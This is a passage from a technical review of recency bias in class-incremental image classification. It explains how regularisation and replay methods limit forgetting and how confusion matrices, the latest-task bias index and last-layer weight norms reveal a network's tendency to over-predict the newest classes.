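# Recency bias in class-incremental learning: why models that learn classes in sequence over-predict the newest ones, and how this is measured and corrected

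## Learning classes in sequence: the setting and the two main ways to limit forgetting

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns classes in successive groups and must then tell all of them apart. Neural networks trained this way tend to assign too many test items to the classes they learned last. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) reported an extreme case in *iCaRL*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, ten classes at a time, with nothing to keep it from forgetting earlier classes. After the tenth group, the network assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes. The test set has the same number of images in each class, so the network could classify at most 10% of them correctly.

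Methods that protect the older classes reduce this effect, but often don't remove it. The network recognises some old classes again but still assigns too many images to the newest ones. This tendency is called recency bias, or task-recency bias in many papers. *SPARS* (2026), which proposes a method for learning in sequence, notes that the bias can also favour old classes, though it more often favours new ones.

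### The setting

In class-incremental learning, a task is a group of classes that the network learns in one training session. Task $t$ consists of a set of classes $C^t$ and their training images $D^t$, and no class belongs to two tasks. During session $t$, the network can go through $D^t$ any number of times, but it has no access to earlier data, except for a small store of old examples in some methods. At test time, it must choose among all classes in $C^1 \cup \dots \cup C^t$ without being given the task an image comes from.

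Rebuffi and colleagues also require that memory and computation stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. Without this requirement, one could keep every image and retrain from scratch whenever a new class appears. In practice, a robot may lack the storage, a hospital may have no right to keep the data, and retraining a large network takes a lot of computation.

Class-incremental learning is hard mostly because the learner isn't told which task a test image belongs to. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of an agent that learns about cats and dogs first, and about cows and horses later. In task-incremental learning, the easier setting, the agent always knows which of these two tasks a test image belongs to, so it never has to tell a cat from a cow. In class-incremental learning, it has to make that distinction too.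 Formally, a task-incremental learner receives an image and a task and returns a class within that task, while a class-incremental learner receives only the image and has to identify both the task and the class.

This difference matters especially for recency bias. A task-incremental network can have a separate output layer for each task, and scores from different tasks are never compared. If all its scores for cows and horses were far too high, no test would reveal it, but in the class-incremental setting the same flaw would make the network label cats as cows.

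### From features to probabilities

A network for this problem has two parts. The first and much larger part turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers, its features:

$$\phi(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

The last layer, also called the head or classifier, holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. It turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z_c = w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c$$

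The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and therefore also the highest probability. For training, most methods use the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class $y$ is

$$\ell = -\log p_y .$$

The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

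Raising the logit of a new class can change a prediction even when the features stay the same. Suppose two old classes have logits 2 and 1 and a new class has logit 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 3 to the new class's logit changes these to about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the network now predicts the new class, although it still ranks the first old class above the second.

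The choice of classes in the softmax sum also matters. *Class-incremental learning*, a survey by Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), distinguishes a loss that sums over all classes seen so far from one that sums over only the current task's classes. With the first loss, training on new images also changes the last-layer weights of old classes, and without stored examples it can only push those classes' scores down. The second loss leaves the old classes' last-layer weights unchanged.

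### Forgetting and its four causes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on the current data. When the data change, the weights move to suit the new data and usually leave the values that suited the old, so some forgetting is expected. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues thought it might be mild, because the many small updates could largely cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. But McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that small networks lost earlier material quickly and drastically, which became known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), which recounts this history, also points out that lack of capacity is not the explanation, since the same network can learn the old and new tasks if their examples are mixed together.

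Masana and colleagues separate four causes of forgetting in class-incremental learning. Two of them concern change in the network and arise in task-incremental learning as well:

- Weight drift: learning a new task alters weights on which an old task depends.
- Activation drift: as the weights change, so do the features and outputs that the network computes for a given image. Weights can move a good deal without harm if these outputs stay put, which is why the survey lists the two kinds of drift separately.

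The other two appear only when the network must choose between tasks:

- Inter-task confusion: the network never saw the classes of different tasks together, so it never learned what tells them apart. Features that separate cats from dogs may be useless for separating cats from cows.
- Recency bias: the network learned its tasks separately, so their scores may not be comparable, and usually the latest task has the advantage.

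Inter-task confusion would remain even if the network forgot nothing. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, give a general form of the argument. A network that trains on one part of the data tends to learn simple features that suffice for that part. A feature that helps only when the parts are taken together brings no benefit yet, so the network does not learn it, and preventing forgetting cannot supply it. Their main experiments divide the data at random instead of by class, which excludes recency bias but leaves open how large the effect is between classes.

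The two causes are easy to confuse in a trained network, since both make it classify a cat as a cow. The terms also overlap, because *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses "inter-task confusion" for the share of old-class images that the network assigns to new classes, which recency bias also raises. The survey's narrower meaning is more useful here because the two causes call for different remedies. Lowering one task's scores helps if they are merely too high, but if the features do not distinguish cats from cows, lowering the cow score only replaces one set of errors with another.

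### Regularisation: restraining change

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to limit how much the old network changes. The two main forms penalise changes to its weights and changes to its outputs.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, acts on the weights. When a task ends, the method stores the value $\theta_i^*$ of every weight and an estimate $F_i$ of its importance. While the next task trains, the loss is

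$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Each term pulls a weight back toward its old value, and the weight's importance, $F_i$, sets the strength of the pull. The importance comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities react to a small change in each weight. The pull is weak on weights that hardly affect the old task, so they can change to fit the new one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

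Learning without Forgetting (LwF), from Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, acts on the outputs and needs no old images. Before training on the new task, the method passes every new image through the old network and records the probabilities $q_k$ that it assigns to the old classes. The new network then has two jobs: to learn the correct labels of the new images, and to reproduce the recorded probabilities on those same images. The second job is distillation, the training of one network to imitate the outputs of another. Its loss is

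$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}} q'_k \log p'_k, \qquad q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p'_k$ is the same transformation of the new network's probabilities over the old classes. The temperature $T$, which Li and Hoiem set to 2, gives small probabilities more weight. Recorded values of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the new network also has to match what the old one made of the less likely classes. The weak point is the choice of images. Photographs of cows may say little about how the network treats cats, and Li and Hoiem accept that new images can be a poor sample of the old task.

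Neither method was designed for class-incremental learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Atari games and on digit problems in which every task contained all ten digits; Li and Hoiem gave each task its own outputs. The formulas reflect this. Where the last layer grows with each task, EWC does not constrain the new classes' weight vectors, because they have no earlier values. The LwF term above normalises over old classes only, so if every old logit falls by the same amount, neither the $p'_k$ nor the penalty changes. The network can therefore keep its old classes in the same order while all their logits fall relative to those of the new classes.

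### Replay: keeping some old examples

Replay stores a few examples of old classes, called exemplars, and trains on them alongside the new data. Because the model trains on old and new classes together, replay can address inter-task confusion as well as drift. Hess and colleagues think this partly explains replay's success, and they regard feature distillation as only a way to retain knowledge.

A fixed memory holds $K$ exemplars in total, shared equally among the classes seen so far, so each of $t$ classes gets $K/t$. With $K = 2{,}000$, that means 200 exemplars per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred. A growing memory keeps the same number per class throughout. At 20 per class, it expands from 200 exemplars to 2,000 over the same sequence. In another survey, *Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) prefer the fixed kind because a growing memory has no upper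 limit. The usual ways to choose exemplars are random selection and herding, which picks them one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class.

The simplest method is experience replay (ER). At each training step, the version in Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, draws a small batch from the current task and another of equal size from memory, joins them and takes one step on both. In its general form the loss is

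$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over draws from it.

Drawing equal numbers of new and stored images at each training step does not balance the classes. In the last of ten tasks, ten new classes share half of each step and ninety old classes share the other half, so a new class appears nine times as often as an old one if the memory holds only old classes in equal numbers. Many methods instead draw from a single pool of new images and exemplars. With CIFAR-100, this makes the imbalance larger, because each new class has 500 training images while a fixed memory of 2,000 leaves about 22 for each of the ninety old classes.

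Dark Experience Replay (DER) changes what the memory contains. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store each image together with the logits $q$ that the network computed for it at that moment, and later penalise the distance between those logits and the current ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,q)\sim\mathcal{M}}\,\lVert z(x) - q\rVert^2 .$$

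Images enter the memory throughout training by reservoir sampling, a procedure that gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in the store and needs no signal that a task has ended. A variant, DER++, also stores the correct label $y$ and adds the ER term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER++}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big].$$

Buzzega and colleagues added the label because logits stored just after a sudden change of data may still be heavily biased towards the previous tasks. The two variants belong to both families because they replay old images and, as in distillation, train the network to match its own earlier outputs.

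For recency bias, the use of raw logits is an important detail. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, split the squared distance for any group of $n$ classes into two parts:

$$\lVert z - q\rVert^2 = n\,(\mu_z - \mu_q)^2 + \lVert u - r\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mu_z$ and $\mu_q$ are the average current and stored logits of the group, and $u$ and $r$ are the deviations from those averages. The first part keeps the group's average logit close to its stored value, which LwF does not do. The second part preserves the pattern within the group, much as LwF does. Keeping the average in place matters even for classes the network had not yet learned when it stored the image. DER normally gives the last layer an output for every class from the start, so the stored logits for a tiger photograph may include scores for cups and butterflies from before the network had seen either.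 Training had pushed those scores down, and matching them later limits the cup score on pictures of tigers.

### The usual test bed

Rebuffi and colleagues also proposed the protocol that much of the field still follows. Researchers put the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in a random order, the same for every method, and train the network on them in equal groups, most often ten tasks of ten classes or five of twenty. After each task, they test the network on images from all the classes so far. The memory usually holds 2,000 exemplars, and the network is usually a 32-layer ResNet, a standard image network. These details vary between papers; Deng and colleagues, for example, use ten tasks with an 18-layer ResNet and a main memory of only 500 exemplars.

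The usual score is average accuracy. If $a_{t,i}$ is the accuracy on test images of task $i$ after training on task $t$, then

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}.$$

Papers report either the accuracy after the last task or the mean of $A_1, A_2, \dots$ over the whole sequence, which Rebuffi and colleagues call average incremental accuracy. The mean is normally higher because it includes the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse. A network with $A_1 = 80\%$ and $A_2 = 40\%$ has a final accuracy of 40% and an average incremental accuracy of 60%, so the two measures are not comparable.

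Average accuracy also mixes errors within a task with errors between tasks. Deng and colleagues separate them with the identity $J = C - X$. Here $J$ is the ordinary accuracy over all classes, and $C$ is the accuracy the network would have if it were given the correct task for each image. $X$ is the share of images that the network would classify correctly if given the task but otherwise assigns to another task. Recency bias lowers $J$ by raising $X$, and so does much of inter-task confusion. To see which tasks receive the misplaced images, researchers use a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many test images from each true class the network assigned to each class.

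## What confusion matrices show for fine-tuning, regularisation and replay

In a confusion matrix, the entry $M_{ab}$, in row $a$ and column $b$, counts the test images of class $a$ that the network assigned to class $b$. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other entry counts errors.

With 100 classes, the matrix has 10,000 entries, too many to read one by one, so researchers often pool the classes by task. The task confusion matrix has the entries

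$$N_{ij} = \sum_{a \in C^i}\;\sum_{b \in C^j} M_{ab},$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of test images from task $i$ that the network assigned to any class of task $j$. Its diagonal counts the images that ended up in the right task, including those that got the wrong class within it.

Each row of the confusion matrix adds up to the number of test images in that class, whatever the network predicts, while each column adds up to the number of times the network predicted that class. If the network predicts the newest classes too often, their column totals rise and those of the older classes fall. When the classes are listed in the order the network learned them, this appears as a vertical band at the right-hand edge of the matrix.

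### A worked example

Suppose a network has learned three tasks, and each task has 100 test images. Its task confusion matrix might look like this:

| True task | Assigned to task 1 | Assigned to task 2 | Assigned to task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| Task 3 | 2 | 3 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 47 | 63 | 190 | 300 |

The last column holds 190 predictions, compared with 100 if they were divided evenly. Recall and precision show the same imbalance. Recall is the share of a task's images that the network assigns to that task, and precision is the share of the network's predictions for a task that are right. Task 3 has a recall of 95% but a precision of 95/190, or 50%. Task 1 has a recall of 40% and a precision of 40/47, or 85%.

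The network has high recall on task 3 and low recall on task 1. However, it is usually right when it assigns an image to task 1, and wrong half the time when it assigns one to task 3. We would expect this combination from a network that favours the newest task. If it had lost the ability to recognise task 1, its few predictions of task 1 would tend to be wrong as well.

The errors also went mostly towards the newest task. The network misclassified 95 images from the two old tasks as task 3 classes, and only 5 task 3 images as old classes. Between tasks 1 and 2, it made 10 errors in one direction and 5 in the other.

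The matrix's diagonal adds up to 185 of 300 images, so accuracy over all classes is at most 62%, and lower if the network confuses classes within a task. The network assigned the other 115 images, or 38%, to the wrong task. In the identity $J = C - X$ from Deng and colleagues, $X$ is therefore at most 38%, because it excludes images that the network would misclassify even if given the task.

### An index for the last column

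Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, reduce the lean towards the newest task to a single number, the Latest Task Prediction Bias (LTB). It is the average entry in the last column, leaving out the newest task's own row:

$$\text{LTB}_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} N_{it}.$$

In the example, this gives $(50 + 45)/2 = 47.5$. Each task has 100 test images, so on average the network assigns 47.5% of an old task's images to the newest task. The same calculation for the other columns gives 3.5% for task 1 and 6.5% for task 2.

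The LTB can be above zero even for a network with no bias toward any task, so it should be compared with a baseline. A network that picks one of three tasks at random has an LTB of 33%, and with ten tasks the figure is 10%. The LTB also does not separate recency bias from general confusion between tasks. If the rows of the confusion matrix were (50, 25, 25), (25, 50, 25) and (25, 25, 50), the LTB would be 25%, although each column would hold 100 predictions. A high LTB is therefore good evidence of recency bias only if the other columns have much lower values.

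### The first matrices: fine-tuning, distillation and frozen features

In 2016, Rebuffi and colleagues published confusion matrices for four methods, each after training on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues training with nothing to prevent forgetting. It predicted only the last ten classes, so its LTB was 100%.

The second method used distillation without stored examples. Rebuffi and colleagues adapted Learning without Forgetting to a single output layer for all classes and named the result LwF.MC. Its confusion matrix showed predictions in every part of the class sequence, but many more towards the right, under the recently learned classes. Distillation therefore kept the model predicting some old classes but did not remove the bias towards recent ones.

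Unlike the original, this version of distillation has a penalty that rises if all old scores fall together on a new image, because it gives each class its own yes-or-no output instead of using one softmax over the old classes. The model still favoured recent classes.

For the third method, Rebuffi and colleagues froze the features after the first ten classes. They then trained only the last-layer weights for each new group of classes, and froze those too once the group was finished. The resulting network was biased in the opposite direction, towards the first ten classes, which had shaped its features. Learning classes in sequence therefore does not by itself favour the newest ones, and the direction of the bias depends on which parts of the network continue to change.

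Bias towards the first classes is sometimes less harmful than bias towards the newest. The frozen network was less accurate than LwF.MC on CIFAR-100, but more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when Rebuffi and colleagues used all 1,000 classes in groups of 100. A first task with 100 classes probably yields more useful features than one with ten. The ImageNet matrices had the same patterns as those for CIFAR-100, so the direction of each bias did not depend on one set of images.

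The fourth method, iCaRL, combines exemplars with distillation and does not use the last layer to classify. Its predictions were spread almost evenly over all 100 classes.

### Replay and distillation together

By 2019, a common baseline combined exemplars with distillation and used the network's ordinary last layer to classify. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, trained such a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes. They kept 2,000 exemplars, about 25 for each of the 80 old classes in the last session. After the network had learned classes 81 to 100, its confusion matrix showed that it strongly favoured those 20 classes.

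Wu and colleagues present the matrix as a picture. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports error counts for the same division of CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues trained one network on new images and exemplars with the cross-entropy loss alone, and another with distillation added. In the last session, the second network's loss gave distillation a weight of 0.8 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.2. The test set contained 8,000 images of old classes and 2,000 of new ones. The counts of correct images below follow from the reported errors.

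| Test images | Cross-entropy alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Old, classified correctly | 2,640 | 2,674 |
| Old, assigned to another old class | 1,333 | 1,012 |
| Old, assigned to a new class | 4,027 | 4,314 |
| New, classified correctly | 1,686 | 1,617 |
| New, misclassified | 314 | 383 |

Both networks assigned more than half of all old images to the 20 new classes. An old image can be misclassified into any of 99 classes, 20 of which are new, so about 20% of the errors on old images would land in new classes if they were spread evenly. The actual share was 75% with cross-entropy alone and 81% with distillation.

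Zhao and colleagues do not report how many misclassified images from new classes were assigned to old classes and how many to other new ones, so their counts give only a range for the new classes' column totals. An even division across classes would have given the new classes 2,000 of the 10,000 predictions. They received between 5,713 and 6,027 with cross-entropy alone, and between 5,931 and 6,314 with distillation.

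Distillation did reduce errors between old classes, from 1,333 to 1,012. When the network assigned an old image to an old class, it chose the correct one 66% of the time without distillation and 73% with it. Part of this improvement may only reflect difficult images being assigned to new classes instead. In total, the network recognised just 34 more old images and 69 fewer new ones, so overall accuracy fell from 43.3% to 42.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the stronger bias towards new classes to their distillation loss, which, like that of Learning without Forgetting, compares only the old classes with one another.

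The main result is that, with either loss, the model misclassified about half of the images from old classes as new classes. The increase from 4,027 to 4,314 is less certain, because the table gives only one count per method and no measure of variation between runs.

Accuracies reported by Masana and colleagues also suggest that distillation adds little once exemplars are available. After ten tasks on CIFAR-100, Learning without Forgetting reached 30.2% without exemplars and 30.8% with 2,000 of them, while fine-tuning with 2,000 exemplars reached 37.9%. These figures support the finding about overall accuracy but not the one about the direction of the errors, because they do not show which columns the errors fell in.

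### How much replay changes the matrix

Masana and colleagues isolate the effect of replay by showing class and task confusion matrices for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, once without exemplars and once with 2,000. Without exemplars, the network has a large bias towards the last task. Adding them clearly reduces this bias and puts far more predictions on the diagonal. In a five-task comparison with methods designed to correct the bias, the network with exemplars still has a clear bias towards recent tasks, and its final accuracy is 40.9%.

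Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Plastic and Stable Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, found a similar contrast between two more elaborate methods after ten tasks on CIFAR-100. Gradient projection memory (GPM) keeps no old images and instead restricts the direction of each training step to interfere as little as possible with earlier tasks. Its predictions leaned towards the classes of the last task, while those of DER++, which replays old images, leaned much less. This comparison is weaker evidence about replay than that of Masana and colleagues, because the two methods differ in more than their use of stored images.

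Sun and colleagues also ran a separate test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, in which they specified for the networks which task each image came from. GPM's accuracy on old tasks was more stable than that of DER++, which fell as soon as later tasks arrived. The two tests use different images, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a method can preserve old tasks well when each is tested separately but favour the newest task when the network must choose among all classes.

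Łapacz and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with exemplars and calculated the LTB repeatedly during each task. With the ordinary last layer, the average LTB rose as the network learned more tasks. The confusion matrix after the final task showed a severe bias, with far fewer predictions for earlier tasks than for the last one.

For comparison, Łapacz and colleagues also trained a network on the complete data of all tasks so far, adding each new task in turn. In this procedure, called joint incremental training, classes still arrive in sequence, but the network keeps all the old images. The LTB stayed low and stable. They conclude that the usual bias towards the newest task arises because the new task has many more training images than the store of exemplars. The joint network's confusion matrix still showed some bias towards the final task, which a shortage of old images cannot explain.

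Memory size alone does not determine the result. With 2,000 exemplars and ten tasks on CIFAR-100, Łapacz and colleagues report a final accuracy of 21.0% for fine-tuning, while Masana and colleagues report 37.9%. The two groups used different networks and training schedules. A confusion matrix from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how strong the bias will be in another, even if both store the same number of images.

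### Weight penalties and replay on handwritten digits

Penalties on weight changes leave an even more extreme pattern. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It trained a small network with two hidden layers on Split-MNIST, which divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. One of its methods was online EWC, a version of elastic weight consolidation that accumulates its estimates of weight importance during the sequence.

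After the fifth task, online EWC classified almost no images from the first four tasks correctly, systematically assigning them to the two digits of the last task. Its accuracy on those two digits was high. Its overall accuracy was 20.2%, close to what a network would achieve by recognising only two of the ten digits. Training without any protection against forgetting gave 19.3%. But when online EWC only had to choose between the two digits of the image's own task, it was right 99.2% of the time.

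DER++, with 200 stored images, produced a much more balanced matrix and reached 71.1%. It was somewhat weaker on the middle tasks, and most of its remaining errors involved classes from earlier tasks, so the newest task did not dominate this matrix as it did those of Wu and colleagues and Łapacz and colleagues. However, the problem is much easier than CIFAR-100, and DER++ also replays old logits, so we cannot attribute the difference to any single feature of the method.

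A balanced confusion matrix does not guarantee high accuracy. De Haan and colleagues' own method stores no images. Unlike EWC, it lets the protection of old tasks influence the network's activity before the weights change. It misassigned images to both earlier and later tasks, and its accuracy was 51.4%, well above online EWC's but 20 percentage points below DER++'s.

### Accuracy with and without the task

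Many papers include no confusion matrix but report accuracy with and without telling the network which task each test image belongs to. The difference between the two accuracies is a rougher measure of errors between tasks. The table below gives figures from Masana and colleagues for ten-task CIFAR-100 without exemplars. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy with the task given, followed by the percentage without it.

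| Method | After 2 tasks | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.8 / 38.2 | 49.8 / 18.6 | 38.3 / 10.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 61.5 / 39.8 | 60.2 / 21.9 | 56.7 / 13.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 72.0 / 55.4 | 76.7 / 41.6 | 76.6 / 30.2 |

Learning without Forgetting shows the clearest contrast between accuracy with and without the task given. When the network was given the task each example came from, its accuracy was slightly higher after ten tasks than after two, but without that information its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 30.2%. The growing loss therefore came from confusing classes from different tasks, because the network remained good at choosing among the ten classes within any one task.

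Elastic weight consolidation also performed far better than its final accuracy of 13.1% suggests. When given the task, it chose correctly among ten classes in 56.7% of cases. Without the task, it scored only slightly above 10%, the most a network can score if it predicts only the last ten classes. This fits the lopsided confusion matrix that de Haan and colleagues found for the online version of the method, although accuracy alone cannot show which classes the network wrongly predicted.

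Part of the gap, which is 43.6 points for elastic weight consolidation and 46.4 for Learning without Forgetting, comes from the problem becoming harder rather than from recency bias. Given the task, the network chooses among ten classes, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time, whereas without the task it chooses among 100, and guessing would be right 1% of the time. It also has to separate similar classes that happened to fall in different tasks. Masana and colleagues avoid a common measure of forgetting because accuracy on old tasks drops when new classes arrive, even if the network has forgotten nothing.

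Joint training indicates how large this effect can be. De Haan and colleagues trained networks on all tasks at once, so there was no latest task to favour. On Split-MNIST, accuracy was 99.7% with each image's task given and 98.2% without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 98.3% and 92.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, they were 82.0% and 60.0%, a gap of 22 points.

Subtracting such a gap from that of a network trained in sequence does not isolate recency bias, because inter-task confusion also widens the sequential network's gap.

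### What a matrix leaves open

A confusion matrix records which class scored highest for each image but not by how much, so two networks with very different faults can have the same matrix. For example, two networks might each be tested on 100 images of cats, an old class, and 100 of cows, a new one. If both label 50 cats as cows and recognise 95 cows, both matrices have the rows (50, 50) for cats and (5, 95) for cows.

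In the first network, the cow score exceeds the cat score by 1 on the 50 misassigned cats and by 5 on the 95 recognised cows. Lowering every cow score by 2 corrects all 50 cats and keeps all 95 cows correct, which raises accuracy from 72.5% to 97.5%. In the second network, the cow score leads by 3 on both groups. Lowering it by less than 3 corrects no cats, and lowering it by more corrects all 50 but misclassifies all 95 cows, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

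The first network can still tell cats from cows but scores cows too high. The second network's scores show no usable difference between the misassigned cats and the recognised cows. Even then, the matrix does not show whether the features have lost the distinction or still contain it while the last layer makes poor use of it. To find out, researchers have to examine the network itself or change its scores and see which errors disappear.

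The way a paper plots its confusion matrix also affects how strong the bias appears. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted $\log(1+x)$ instead of the count $x$ to make small entries visible. With 100 test images per class, an entry of 10 is plotted at 52% of the value of an entry of 100, and an entry of 1 at 15%. This helps show where errors occur, but it exaggerates rare errors, so a dense band under the newest classes stands out less from the scattered errors around it than it would on a linear scale.

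Normalisation can hide the band. Both Łapacz and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues divide each row by its total, so each entry is the share of a class's or task's images that went to a given destination, and the band stays visible. Dividing each column by its total instead makes every column add up to 100%, however many predictions it contains. In the three-task example, the last column would become 26%, 24% and 50%, and the only remaining sign of the bias would be the low precision of task 3.

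When the old and new groups differ in size, counts and row percentages can give different measures of bias. In Zhao and colleagues' test with cross-entropy alone, the model assigned 4,027 old-class images to new classes and at most 314 new-class images to old ones, a ratio of at least about 13 to 1. As row percentages, these are 50% and at most 16%, a ratio of at least about 3 to 1. The counts are the better test of bias toward new classes. If every pair of classes were confused equally often in both directions, the two counts would be equal, but the percentages would differ because there are four times as many old images.

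Pooling by task also hides how predictions are distributed among the classes within each task. In the three-task example, the 50 images that moved from task 1 to task 3 might be spread over all the classes of task 3 or might all have gone to a single class. The task confusion matrix and the LTB would be the same in both cases. Only the class confusion matrix can show whether the network favours the whole task or one class within it.

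The band appears only if the matrix's columns follow the order in which the classes were learned. In alphabetical order, the same predictions would form scattered stripes. The order also matters in training because it decides which classes come last, and classes that resemble many others may attract more errors.

To measure the effect of task order, Sun and colleagues trained their own method, which averages the networks from successive tasks, on CIFAR-100 with five random task orders. When the model was not told which task an image came from, final accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 40.3%. The standard deviation was 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 over five runs with different random seeds in their main experiment. When the model was told the task, accuracy stayed between 81.2% and 82.0%, so the order mainly affected how often the model confused classes from different tasks.

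A single matrix after the last task therefore cannot fully separate a preference for recent classes from a preference for those particular classes. Researchers can repeat the training with a different final task, or check after every task whether the excess predictions have moved to the newest columns. The repeated LTB measurements by Łapacz and colleagues come close to the second check, because each new task becomes the latest one in turn. With the ordinary last layer, the bias toward the latest task recurred as that task changed, which is hard to explain by the peculiarities of any one group of classes.

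## Where in the network the bias sits: last-layer weights, retrained layers and probes

Researchers have tested whether errors between old and new classes come from the features or the last layer by measuring the last layer's weights and by replacing that layer while keeping the features fixed. With both methods, they found much of the bias in the last layer. However, the features often degrade too, and the two sources of error are harder to separate than these results first suggest.

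### Larger weights for newer classes

Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, used iCaRL to train a network on CIFAR-100 in two halves of 50 classes. In the last layer, the newer 50 classes had much longer weight vectors $w_c$ than the older 50, and larger constants $b_c$. These constants are called bias terms, a standard name that doesn't refer to recency bias. Masana and colleagues also used iCaRL, over a longer sequence of tasks, and found that the last tasks had longer weight vectors and larger bias terms than the earlier ones.

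Zhao and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and calculated the length, or norm, of every weight vector after each one. After the first task, the norms were roughly equal. After each of the other four, the newest 20 classes had much larger norms than all the older ones. The larger norms appeared in a different group of classes each time, so they can't be explained by something particular to certain classes.

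The networks in this experiment had no bias terms, yet they assigned about half of all images of old classes to new classes. Larger bias terms may add to the problem, but they aren't its only cause. When Zhao and colleagues put the bias terms back in a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy changed only slightly.

To see why norms matter, we can write the logit in terms of lengths and an angle:

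$$z_c = \|w_c\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\theta_c + b_c$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the angle between the weight vector and the features. Suppose the feature vector has length 10, and the weight vectors of an old and a new class both have a cosine of 0.3 with it. If the old class's weight vector has length 1 and the new class's has length 1.5, the logits are 3 and 4.5, and softmax makes the new class about 4.5 times as probable as the old one, only because its weight vector is longer.

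A longer vector does not always give a larger logit. With a cosine of −0.3, the same two vectors give logits of −3 and −4.5, so the new class scores lower. Zhao and colleagues point out that negative weights are a common cause. Most image networks set negative features to zero, so a negative weight makes the vector longer but can only lower the logit. For the features (1, 1), the weight vector (1, 1) has a length of 1.4 and gives a logit of 2, while the vector (3, −2) has a length of 3.6 and gives a logit of 1. Their correction method, which shortens the weight vectors of new classes, worked better when they allowed only positive weights.

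The average norm can also be a poor measure when a task adds only a few classes. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies tasks of varying size, notes that a single unusual weight vector can then shift the average a good deal.

### Bias with equal norms

Deng and colleagues tested how much accuracy equal norms would restore in networks trained with Dark Experience Replay (DER), which replays stored logits. Networks that replayed logits with part missing were much less accurate than networks that replayed complete ones. After training, the researchers rescaled the last layer so that every task had the same average norm. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the accuracy gap for DER from 23.74 to 15.05 percentage points. For DER++, which also replays the correct labels, the gap barely changed, from 15.16 to 15.67 points. Unequal norms can therefore account for about a third of the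 accuracy loss in DER and none in DER++. This loss comes from deleting logits and is not a direct measure of recency bias, but the result shows that scores can remain faulty after the norms are equalized.

The direction of a weight vector can favour new classes as well. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) analyses a case in which the learner replays computer-generated images of old classes and trains on real photographs of new ones. The weight vector of a new class then points partly towards whatever distinguishes that class and partly towards whatever distinguishes photographs from generated images. At test time, all images are photographs. In a simplified model with one old and one new class, let $v_s$ be the difference in features between the classes and $v_d$ the difference between photographs and generated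 images. For a photograph of the old class, the new class has a score proportional to

$$\|v_d\|^2 - \|v_s\|^2 ,$$

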